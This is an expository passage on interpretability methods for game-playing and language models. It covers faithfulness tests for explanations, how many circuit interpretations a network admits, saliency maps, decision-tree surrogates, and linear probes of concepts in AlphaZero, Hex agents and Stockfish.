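An explanation might help the judge only because any chess talk would, perhaps by making the judge think longer. To rule this out, the test needs a comparison with an explanation from another case. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) uses text from a different puzzle for this purpose. But this comparison still leaves move quality as a confound. A sound argument for king to d6 is specific to that position, so it will beat an argument about another position even if it has nothing to do with the system. A stricter control is an argument for the same move from a grandmaster or another engine with no access to the system's computation.

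Mayne and colleagues ran a comparison of this stricter kind. They tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, mostly about tables of personal or medical data, and the models' own explanations closed 11 to 37% of the gap in the judges' predictions. They then took the strongest models and replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The figure fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and the loss across five families was between 1.7 and 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this loss as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model that had played no part in the decision. The substitutes may have been accurate too, if different models weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways, so the benefit that remained could still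 come from faithful explanations, but it isn't evidence about one model in particular.

Running an explanation method on an untrained network can reveal explanations that describe the board rather than the system. The experimenter replaces the learned parameters with random ones and produces the explanation again. If the method still reports that king safety drove the output, the report must come from the position or the method itself, because the random network has learned nothing about chess. Lago and colleagues applied this check to heatmaps for a detector of breast lesions, and one method's heatmaps changed much more consistently than the other's after randomization. Passing the check shows that an explanation depends on what the network learned, but the explanation can still be wrong.

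The system's mistakes are the most useful test cases, because in them a good argument leads to a different move from the one the system chose. Suppose that in the invented example the system blundered in 20 of the 100 positions, and that the judge without explanations predicted 76 of the 80 good moves and 2 of the 20 blunders. If explanations raise the total from 78 to 80 by adding two good moves, the judge may only have learned some chess from them. If they instead raise the number of correctly predicted blunders from 2 to 4, they have doubled the judge's success where chess knowledge doesn't help. Four out of 20 is still too few to rely on, which is why Poché and colleagues recommend over-sampling errors.

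Finding the mistakes of a system stronger than any person takes care. Endgame tables identify them with certainty in simple positions. Elsewhere, one can compare the policy's move with the move chosen by a long search, or use positions where two versions of the system prefer different moves, like those Schut and colleagues collected. An explanation of the later version should predict that version's choice better than it predicts the earlier version's. Mistakes may come from unusual computations, so an explanation that works for them needs a separate test on ordinary moves.

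Results on such hard cases are less encouraging than Mayne and colleagues' results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests language models' explanations of their own mistakes and unusual behaviour, with the conversation alone as the baseline. None of the five judges did consistently better with the explanations. Training the models further to explain themselves produced text that helped weak judges but hurt strong ones, because it contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong. A score therefore depends on both the explanation and the judge, and a gain for a weak judge may disappear with a stronger one.

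### Is there only one faithful explanation?

Several explanations could still pass all these tests. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of a network's mechanism are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

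Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network might compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for each case where one input is 1 and the other is 0. The researchers first searched for circuits and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logical steps. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that implemented them. Both algorithms fitted the network, in a total of 159 ways. All 159 passed a demanding intervention test, in which changing the neurons had exactly the effect that changing the corresponding step of the algorithm would have.

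Across networks of different sizes, fewer than 2% had exactly one such match between algorithm and neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The median fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, which offers some hope that a network that has to learn all of chess would have fewer interpretations, but the decline levelled off after four functions.

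*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circuit always has more than one interpretation, because an interpretation depends on the level of detail chosen, so the useful question is when two interpretations are equivalent. This explains some of the multiplicity, since "the policy favours safe kings" and a neuron-by-neuron description of how it does so can both be true. But Méloux and colleagues held the level of description fixed and counted explanations that conflict because they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

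Another objection is that the competing circuits may be interchangeable versions of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) calls this the strongest objection to its finding that circuit evidence changes with reasonable choices of analysis, but it measured the circuits it found and showed that they are not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines the question in full-sized language models by testing every subset of selected groups of neurons. When the model had low confidence in its answer, several subsets could often perform the task, and fewer could when its confidence was high. If game networks behave similarly, explanations will be least unique in positions where the policy does not clearly favor one move, which are often the positions people ask about.

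Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may not need to be unique if someone only wants to predict or control a system. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Where uniqueness does matter, they doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would help, because one extra component is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

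For AlphaZero, this limits some claims more than others. Many different circuits could make the preference for A depend on king safety, and an experiment can confirm or refute that dependence without identifying the circuit. The endgame-table explanation of king to d6 is false whichever circuit AlphaZero uses. But passing a test isn't enough to establish that particular neurons compute king safety by a particular rule, because an explanation with different neurons or a different rule might pass equally well. The only way to find out is to look for such an explanation.

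## Highlighting inputs and fitting simpler models

Two common kinds of post-hoc explanation need little knowledge of a network's internals. A saliency map is a heatmap over an input, such as a chessboard or a game screen, that marks the parts that mattered most to an output. A surrogate is a simpler model, often a decision tree, that imitates the network's choices so that people can study it instead of the network.

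Saliency methods differ in how they measure the importance of each input. Gradient methods calculate how fast the output would change with a tiny change in each input number. Perturbation methods make a larger change, such as removing a chess piece, then run the network again and compare the outputs.

### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used perturbation on agents that had learned Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders from reward. Their method blurs one small patch of the current frame. If I is the frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at the centre of the patch and fades out around it, the altered frame is, pixel by pixel,

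I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain without adding a new object to the screen, as a grey square would. The network then processes both frames. Its policy begins as a raw score u for each action, which a later step turns into probabilities, and the saliency of the patch is

S = ½ Σ (u − u′)²

summed over the actions. Suppose the raw scores for up, stay and down are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. S is then ½ (1 + 0.04 + 0.04), or 0.54. Repeating this across the frame produces the map. A second map does the same for the value, using ½ (V − V′)².

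This formula can highlight a patch that has no effect on the policy. If blurring another patch raised all three raw scores by 1, that patch's saliency would be 1.5, almost three times the ball's. But the probabilities would not change, because they depend only on the differences between raw scores. Greydanus and colleagues used raw scores because the maps were sharper.

The researchers also tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They trained some agents to copy an expert player and added "hint pixels" to the screen that showed the expert's likely move. Control agents saw random hints. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps highlighted the hint pixels only for the agents that could use them. Among 31 students who watched both agents play, the share who judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 35.5% to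 58.1% after they saw the maps. This is good evidence that a map can reveal a strong dependence on one part of the screen.

The method gives weaker support to the paper's interpretations of ordinary play. The Pong agent often won with a shot its opponent could not return, and while the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and hardly any of the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that exploited a predictable opponent. That may be right, but the agent's network has a memory and the method blurs only the latest frame, so the agent could have been using the ball's position from earlier frames.

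### Does the piece matter to this move?

A chess player usually wants to know which pieces matter to a particular move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes a position where the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's queen and rook. The tactic depends on a white knight that protects the bishop. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but earlier methods highlighted it because removing it makes every white move much worse. They also highlighted a black pawn on c6, because removing it makes a different move, bishop to b4, more attractive.

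The paper's method, SARFA, tries to exclude both. It starts from Q(a), the agent's estimate of the outcome after each move a, and converts the estimates into shares:

P(a) = exp Q(a) / Σ exp Q(b), summed over all moves b

Then Δp is the fall in the chosen move's share when the piece disappears. The method also works out shares among the other moves alone, before and after, and measures how far the second set departs from the first with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when they are identical. The final score is

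K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low if either one is low. In an invented example, the estimates for three moves start at 2 for bishop to b6, 0 for bishop to b4 and 1 for a third move.

| Piece removed | New Q for b6, b4, third move | Fall in Q for b6 | Δp | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White queen | −1, −3, −2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White knight | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
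| Black pawn | 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

An older method that scored pieces by the fall in Q would rank the queen first. SARFA gives the queen zero and ranks the knight first. The pawn's score is lower than the knight's but still substantial, arguably rightly, because in this example the agent would switch to b4 if the pawn were gone. That makes the pawn a correct answer to "why b6 rather than b4?", though it isn't part of the tactic that makes b6 strong. By scoring the pawn lower, the formula gives more weight to the kind of reason a chess teacher would give, whether or not the agent's choice depended on something else.

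SARFA's evaluation also favours the teacher's reasons. Three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their choices with a score of 0.92, where chance is 0.5 and perfect agreement is 1. In a separate study, club players solved 72% of puzzles with these maps, 57% with no map and 41% with maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues. The maps explained the winning move, so they also served as hints. These results show that SARFA's maps are plausible and useful to players, but they provide little evidence about faithfulness. The chess agent was also not self-taught, because it was a version of Stockfish that used hand-written evaluation.

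Puri and colleagues list limits of their method. Removing pieces can't show that an empty square or an open file mattered, and it may create impossible positions. The method also tests pieces one at a time. If either of two rooks is enough to guard the back rank, removing either one changes nothing, so both may score zero. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions when features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

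### From a map to a testable claim

A saliency map shows which parts of the input a network is sensitive to, but the viewer has to infer why. Bright squares around White's king would be consistent with either "the policy keeps the king safe" or "the policy uses the king to attack a pawn".

For *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed 90 papers and found, in 11 of them, 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on saliency maps. All 46 treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with further evidence. For one, the researchers just produced more maps from other runs of the game, and for the other two they changed the game and observed the agent's response. Some claims could not be tested. For example, one paper said that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had mistaken a diver for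 an enemy, but did not say what observation would show that it hadn't.

Atrey and colleagues recommend putting such claims into a standard form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. They then test the claim by changing the game instead of the pixels, because a blurred patch creates a screen the game would never display, and the network's response to it may not mean much. Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games, lets researchers move the bricks or the enemies and redraws the screen correctly. If the map reflects a concept, the saliency should move with that concept. The team tested three claims this way, using gradient maps, blur maps and maps made by masking whole objects.

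The first claim concerned Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The saliency map highlights this tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers moved the brick pattern sideways, the tunnel became less salient after a shift left and more salient after a shift right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original saliency. The map therefore does not support the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are. The agent might still aim at a tunnel in one particular place, which the experiment could not rule out because it measured only saliency and not where the ball went.

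The second claim came from Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own figure. The researchers guessed that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorized route. They tested this by resetting the score to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, typically because it died earlier, and the loss varied between changes. But the score's saliency followed almost the same course each time. With object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not what the agent used it for or which changes would reduce its reward most.

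The third claim, which came from watching saliency maps, was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player, because the agent has learned to avoid them. On object maps from 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was weak, and it was positive for some enemies and negative for others. Blur maps showed a modest correlation in the expected direction, between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.04 for object maps and from −0.13 to 0.13 for blur maps.

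The three claims were typical of what people infer from saliency maps, and the tests fully supported none of them. The experiments cover two games and one training algorithm, so they don't show that every such claim is false. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring an agent's behaviour and cannot explain it by themselves.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

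Some maps barely depend on what the network learned, a more basic problem that comparison with an untrained network can expose. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed this comparison in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and applied it to gradient methods on image classifiers. They randomized each network one layer after another, from the output back to the input, and made a new map at each stage. Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer, changed a great deal. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works backwards from the output, gave almost the same map even when every layer was random. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

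These maps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no training. In a network with a single layer of local filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units changes at the edges of objects even when the filters are random, so the map still shows their outlines.

Looking at the maps did not reliably reveal the problem. Integrated Gradients, another common method, multiplies gradients by the input, so the shape of the input carries over into the map. A bird remained visible after the researchers randomized many layers, although the signed values in the map no longer correlated with the original ones.

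*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the images. It used composite pictures in which only one of several objects determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these pictures, with maps that highlighted the right object and differed from those of a random network. So a method that fails on one set of images may work on another.

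### An impossibility theorem

SHAP and Integrated Gradients appeal to many users because they have mathematical guarantees. Both are complete, meaning the features' scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as a black screen. Both are also linear, which here means if a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own contribution.

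*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores with these two properties can fail to show what happens when a feature changes. Suppose a model has one feature, and its output is 0 at the baseline, where the feature is 0, and 0.5 at the current input, where the feature is 1. Completeness then fixes the score at 0.5. The output may still be rising at this point, or it may have peaked at 0.9 a little earlier and be falling. The score is the same in both cases, although increasing the feature slightly would raise the output in the first and lower it in the second.

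The general theorem makes two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range of interest. The other assumption is that the possible models include ones that behave in either of the ways the user wants to distinguish and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this. Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the scores satisfies

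specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour, such as a rising output, when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Both refer to the worst case among the possible models. A coin toss that ignores the model has a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1, and in the worst case the scores do no better.

Extra knowledge about a network could improve on this worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested how the methods do in practice by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

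The theorem applies more directly to game screens than to chessboards. It assumes that features vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to features with more than a few possible values. Most entries in AlphaZero's board input are either 0 or 1. The theorem does not cover the methods of Greydanus and Puri, which lack the two properties, though Bilodeau and colleagues note that nobody has established mathematically when perturbation methods are reliable.

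They advise choosing an exact question and testing the model directly to answer it, which can take many runs. In their example with ten continuous features, detecting a dependence at least 90% of the time without false alarms takes about 20,000 runs. On a chessboard, checking whether the policy would still prefer a move without a certain rook takes only one.

### Saliency maps since 2025

More recent work has tried to use saliency maps more carefully. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) adds up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, reducing each map to a short list of numbers. It compares these numbers between agents trained under different conditions, follows them through training, checks them against behaviour, and repeats the analysis with other saliency methods. Using the same frames throughout training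 ensures that any change in the map comes from the network, so a method that only traces edges would show no change.

Beylier and colleagues applied this procedure to four learning algorithms on Atari games, to a modified Pong and to simulated human movement. It revealed strategies that the reward had accidentally encouraged and agents that relied too heavily on redundant senses, and these patterns corresponded to measurable differences in behaviour. However, they say that the numbers alone cannot establish whether a policy uses the highlighted features.

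Researchers also have no settled way to score the maps. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they commonly remove parts of the input and measure how much worse the agent performs. But *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that such scores depend on how finely the test divides the input and what replaces the removed parts.

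In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue that without an independent record of the true mechanism, a saliency map can look convincing but be wrong, and nobody can tell. They therefore rebuilt the Atari console as a program that gradient methods can analyse. The program exactly reproduces the memory and screen of a reference emulator on 64 games. Researchers can now use a saliency method to identify which byte of a game's code coloured a given pixel, then check the answer. The paper shows that this check is feasible but does not yet rank existing methods.

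### Decision trees that imitate an agent

A decision tree applies a series of simple tests to a state, such as whether the ball is above the paddle, and each path through the tests ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which fits such a tree to a trained network. The network first plays some games, and VIPER records each state with the action the network took. It fits a tree to these examples and lets the tree play. The tree's mistakes lead to new states, so VIPER records what the network would have done there, adds these examples to the rest and fits another tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

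VIPER also gives more weight to states where the choice of action matters. The weight is the gap between the network's estimates for the best and worst actions, which is large when the ball is about to pass the paddle and small when moving in either direction would work.

An example in the paper shows why simple agreement is a poor measure. With the example's size parameter set to 19, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A side passage 18 steps to the left leads to a reward of 60, and the right-hand end of the corridor, 19 steps from the start, has a reward of slightly less than 60. The expert walks left and turns into the passage.

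| Surrogate | Agreement with the expert in the states it visits | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 19 of 20 (95%) | 0 |
| Always goes right | 1 of 20 (5%) | Almost 60 |

The first surrogate acts differently from the expert only at the passage, the one place where the choice of action determines the episode's outcome. The second earns nearly the full reward by a completely different route, so matching the expert's reward doesn't guarantee matching its choices either.

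For Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point in testing, as the original network did. A version of the procedure without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. But the network takes pixels as input, while the tree takes seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. The tree therefore cannot show how the network finds the ball, and it may combine position and speed in a way that the network doesn't.

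A simplified version of Pong gave clearer evidence of a difference between the tree and the original network. VIPER's tree had only 31 nodes and also played perfectly in testing. Bastani and colleagues then used a program to search for starting positions from which the tree would lose, and found one near the edge of the screen where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail there, so anyone who had used the tree to explain it would have reported a weakness the network didn't have.

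Even if a surrogate agreed with the original system in every state, this would not show that the two compute their actions in the same way, and any prediction test has this limit. Maier and colleagues raise this objection to a more recent surrogate for Atari agents, because the strongest measure of that surrogate's correctness is its agreement with another system that nobody understands. Decision trees can also fail to imitate the original system, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that they perform poorly when a tree is a bad approximation of the expert.

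The objection does not apply if the tree replaces the network, as Bastani and colleagues intended, because they wanted a controller whose safety they could prove. When the tree makes the decisions, its tests explain them faithfully, although few people could follow a tree with 769 nodes.

### Finding something to test

The best argument for both methods is that they suggest hypotheses with little effort. A person watching an Atari agent has thousands of pixels and millions of parameters to consider, and a saliency map narrows the search to a few objects. A decision tree can suggest a more specific rule, such as that the agent moves up whenever the ball is more than a certain distance above the paddle. Moving the ball across that threshold and watching the original agent would test the rule without assuming that the network contains anything like a tree.

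The same approach helped with an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man badly. The maps suggested to Greydanus and colleagues that the agent was following the corridors and ignoring the ghosts, so they looked at the reward. They noticed that the agent received zero when a ghost caught it, so the game never directly penalized capture. This is true whether or not the maps were faithful. Retraining the agent with a penalty for each capture would test whether the missing penalty was why it ignored the ghosts.

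## Finding human concepts in the network's activations

If AlphaZero's policy gives a move a high probability because it keeps the king safe, the network must compute something like king safety somewhere between the board and the policy. Saliency maps and surrogates can't show whether it does, because neither method tests for concepts inside the network. Researchers can test for a concept with a probe, a small model that predicts the concept's value in a position from the network's activations. If the probe predicts well in new positions, the activations contain information about the concept in a form that the probe can extract, but this doesn't show whether the network itself uses that information.

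### How a linear probe works

The experimenter first defines the concept as a function, c, that assigns a number to every position. For "the side to move has both bishops", c is 1 or 0. For king safety, it might be the score from an engine's hand-written formula. The network then processes many positions, and for each one the experimenter records c and the activations z at a chosen layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

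g(z) = w · z + b

To fit the probe, a program chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimize

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ Σ|w|

The first term is the probe's squared error. The second penalizes large weights in a way that sets many to exactly zero, so the trained probe is sparse, meaning it relies on relatively few activations. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network's parameters stay fixed while the probe is trained.

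The probe's score has to come from held-out positions, which played no part in the fitting. The usual measure is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g(z))² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average value of the concept. Suppose the concept is 0, 1, 2 and 3 in four held-out positions and the probe predicts 0.2, 0.9, 2.3 and 2.6. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.16, which add up to 0.30. Guessing the average of 1.5 every time would produce squared errors of 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, or 5 in total. So r² is 1 − 0.30/5, or 0.94. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, researchers usually report the percentage of correct answers instead.

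A linear probe is restricted to a weighted sum so that it can compute very little by itself. Every concept defined in this way is a function of the position, so a powerful enough probe could work out king safety from the board without any help from the network. McGrath and colleagues note that the network's layers cannot create information about a position, but they can make it more accessible to a linear probe.

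### Ruling out the probe's own learning

Even a linear probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. AlphaZero's input marks each side's pawns on a separate grid, so a probe on the raw input can find the difference in pawns by counting. A perfect score for that concept deep inside the network would therefore be no evidence that training had produced it. By contrast, a weighted sum of the raw input captures being in check badly, because check depends on whether anything stands between the king and the attacking piece.

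Probes can also find concepts in an untrained network, because it mixes the input into thousands of new combinations, some of which may happen to be useful. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, notes that probes often score remarkably well on untrained networks, depending on the architecture. Convolutional networks such as AlphaZero's, which apply the same small filters across the whole board, preserve more of the input's structure than networks that connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next.

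A probe with many weights can also appear to succeed by fitting noise. Each layer of the AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied has 16,384 activations, 256 for each square, and they fitted most of their probes to 100,000 positions. At that size, an ordinary linear fit without the sparsity penalty would account for about 16% of the variation in random targets, but it would not predict the targets for held-out positions.

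McGrath and colleagues compared their probes with three controls: probes on the raw input, probes on the untrained network, and probes fitted to random targets. The probes fitted to random targets scored zero in every layer. If a concept scores low on the raw input and the untrained network but high on the trained one, training must have changed how the network represents positions in a way relevant to the concept.

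### What AlphaZero's activations contain

The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive and held out 30,000 of them for testing. For concepts, they used the components of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and added 116 functions of their own, such as one that checks whether the side to move can capture the opponent's queen. They fitted a separate probe for each concept at every layer, and repeated this for copies of the network saved during a million training steps. The results show which concepts become readable, when in training, and at which layers.

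For many concepts, probe scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rose quickly over the network's first layers and levelled off by about the tenth. From 64,000 steps on, for example, a probe after ten layers could predict Stockfish's total score for a position with an r² above 0.75. Through self-play, the network evidently learned some of the distinctions that human experts had written into Stockfish.

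Some concepts became harder to read from the network's activations later in training. After about 100,000 steps, Stockfish's score for material was less predictable from the network's later layers than from its earlier ones. The score for threats became easier to predict as AlphaZero improved, then harder. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers may be used to choose a move or to compute something outside the researchers' list of concepts. The decline for threats could also mean that the network had learned a better way to assess them than Stockfish's formula, so its activations predicted the formula's score less accurately.

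To see how the concepts related to the network's output, the researchers fitted a second simple model, which predicts AlphaZero's value v from the concepts themselves:

v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

Here c is a list of concept scores, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. When c contained only the differences in the number of each kind of piece, the weights settled near the textbook piece values after 128,000 steps. With broader concepts, material gained weight early, while king safety, threats and mobility gained most of theirs after 32,000 steps. Imbalance, Stockfish's score for particular combinations of pieces, had a weight close to zero in the value model, and a probe could predict it from the early layers but not from the last one. The network may compute imbalance-related information for some other purpose or as a by-product of computing something else. The early-layer probe alone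 would have suggested that imbalance plays a role in the evaluation, which it doesn't seem to.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between saved copies of the network before seeing the other results. The copy from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 in all 100 games, which Kramnik attributed mainly to a better grasp of material. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the greatest change he saw was in king safety. His assessment agrees well with the weights and is based on the games rather than the activations, but it is still one expert's interpretation of why one copy won.

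Neither kind of evidence explains individual moves. Four training runs produced different replies for Black to the Ruy Lopez opening. In two runs, the policy gave the pawn move a6 a probability of 86 to 89%, while in the other two it gave the knight move Nf6 89 to 93%. Strong players consider the moves about equally good, and neither wins material, so knowing that a network assigns pieces their textbook values doesn't help explain why it favors one move over the other.

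### The errors of a probe

A probe's mistakes can reveal how the network differs from the concept's definition. McGrath and colleagues looked at the test positions where the probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's total score. In 12 of these positions, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

If Black's queen has just captured White's, Stockfish's formula counts Black as a queen ahead even when White can recapture. This doesn't hurt Stockfish's play, because its search follows an exchange to the end before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange and rely on the network's forecast, so that forecast has to account for the recapture. McGrath and colleagues propose that this explains the outliers and is a sign that the network does a minimal amount of look-ahead.

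The explanation fits how the two engines work, but it is based on a dozen positions that the researchers chose because the errors were large. It would be stronger if the probe also favoured White in ordinary test positions where Black's queen is about to be captured. The explanation is also supported by a probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, whose accuracy kept rising through the later layers after accuracy for most concepts had levelled off. Later researchers have probed directly for a network's future moves and combined this with interventions.

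### Concepts represented and concepts played

Hex makes it easier to compare what a network represents with what it does. Two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A *bridge* is a pair of non-adjacent stones of one colour that share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can connect the stones by filling the other, so a bridge is as good as a direct connection.

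Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied nine such patterns in an agent trained by AlphaZero's method on a 9×9 board. They generated 2,500 boards for each pattern. The boards without the pattern had the same number of stones, with the relevant ones scattered at random, so a probe could not succeed by counting stones. As a control, they moved every cell to a new place according to a fixed rule and fitted another probe to the network's activations on these scrambled boards, which contain the same information but no patterns that matter in Hex. *Selectivity* is the difference in accuracy between the two probes. If a probe for bridges were right 90% of the time and its scrambled counterpart 65%, selectivity would be 25 points.

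This control changed the conclusions about some patterns. Probes easily detected two patterns called ladders, which occur along the edge of the board, but they also did well on the scrambled boards, so selectivity was low. This may be because edge patterns can take fewer forms and are easy to recognize in any arrangement. Judged by accuracy alone, ladders would have seemed to be among the network's best-learned concepts.

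The researchers then tested whether the agent could use each pattern. They built 100 positions per pattern in which the agent would win if it replied correctly and lose otherwise. For a bridge, the opponent fills one of the two cells and the agent must fill the other. By the end of training, the agent passed these tests for all the patterns that help connect stones.

Performance on the tests began to improve before the probes' accuracy did, and the full agent improved before its policy alone did. The search probably found the right reply by trying out moves, and the network learned the pattern later by training on the search's choices. Partway through training, the explanation "the agent saved the bridge because its network recognized it" could therefore have been false even though the agent saved the bridge. To tell whether the network recognized the bridge or the search found the reply,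 a test of play must also examine the policy on its own.

The opposite kind of pattern is the *dead cell*, which can no longer affect the result, whoever fills it. A person who understands the concept never plays there. The network represented dead cells less well than other patterns, and the finished agent still filled them in 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent has no reason to avoid a wasted move if it wins anyway. A commentator who attributed a subtle purpose to such a move would be making it up.

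Lovering and colleagues point out two limits of the comparison. They did not alter the network's representation of a pattern to see whether the network played differently. Also, every test of a helpful pattern involved a chain that was about to connect, so an agent could in principle pass all of them by learning only to stop the opponent's winning chain. They think this is unlikely to fully explain the results because success rates varied between patterns, but the rates were similar.

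### Is a readable concept an important one?

Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, measured a concept's importance separately, by training networks without it. They used a recent version of Stockfish, which evaluates positions with a small neural network instead of the old formula. This network learns from a fixed collection of positions, so it is not self-taught, but in this experiment the positions came from Leela Chess Zero, a self-taught engine. For each of six concepts, they removed every position that contained it, trained a network on the rest, and had it play 9,000 games against a normally trained one. The more Elo (chess rating) points the network lost, the more important they judged the concept to be.

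| Positions removed from training | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The researchers included the last concept because it should be irrelevant, and the loss measured for it is within the margin of error. A loss of 31.6 points means scoring about 45.5% against the normal network.

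Across the six concepts, the accuracy of a linear probe on the normal network correlated with importance at 0.69. Pálsson and Björnsson call this moderate, but it is also uncertain, because with six concepts, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in eight. The clearest problem is that probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, but the bishop pair was worth twice as many Elo points. A network that tracks bishops and knights to assess material will probably make both pairs easy to detect, whatever it does with them afterwards.

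Probe accuracy became a better guide to a concept's importance when the researchers also probed the network trained without that concept. Accuracy was clearly lower in that network for important concepts but hardly changed for unimportant ones. The size of this drop correlated with importance at 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for probes that were themselves small neural networks. These are the best results from several combinations tested on the same six concepts, so the correlations may be weaker for other concepts or networks. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network, which is the more common control, did not help. The better comparison requires retraining the network for each concept, which few people could afford for a network the size of AlphaZero.

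Elo points are also an imperfect measure of use. Removing positions may deprive the network of other lessons in them, and Elo points measure importance over thousands of games, not in one position. Still, the retrained networks changed in ways that make sense. The one that had never seen an advantage in bishop pairs undervalued the second bishop, and the one that had never seen an advantage in knight pairs overvalued the second knight. So the normal network seems to have learned that the second knight is worth slightly less.

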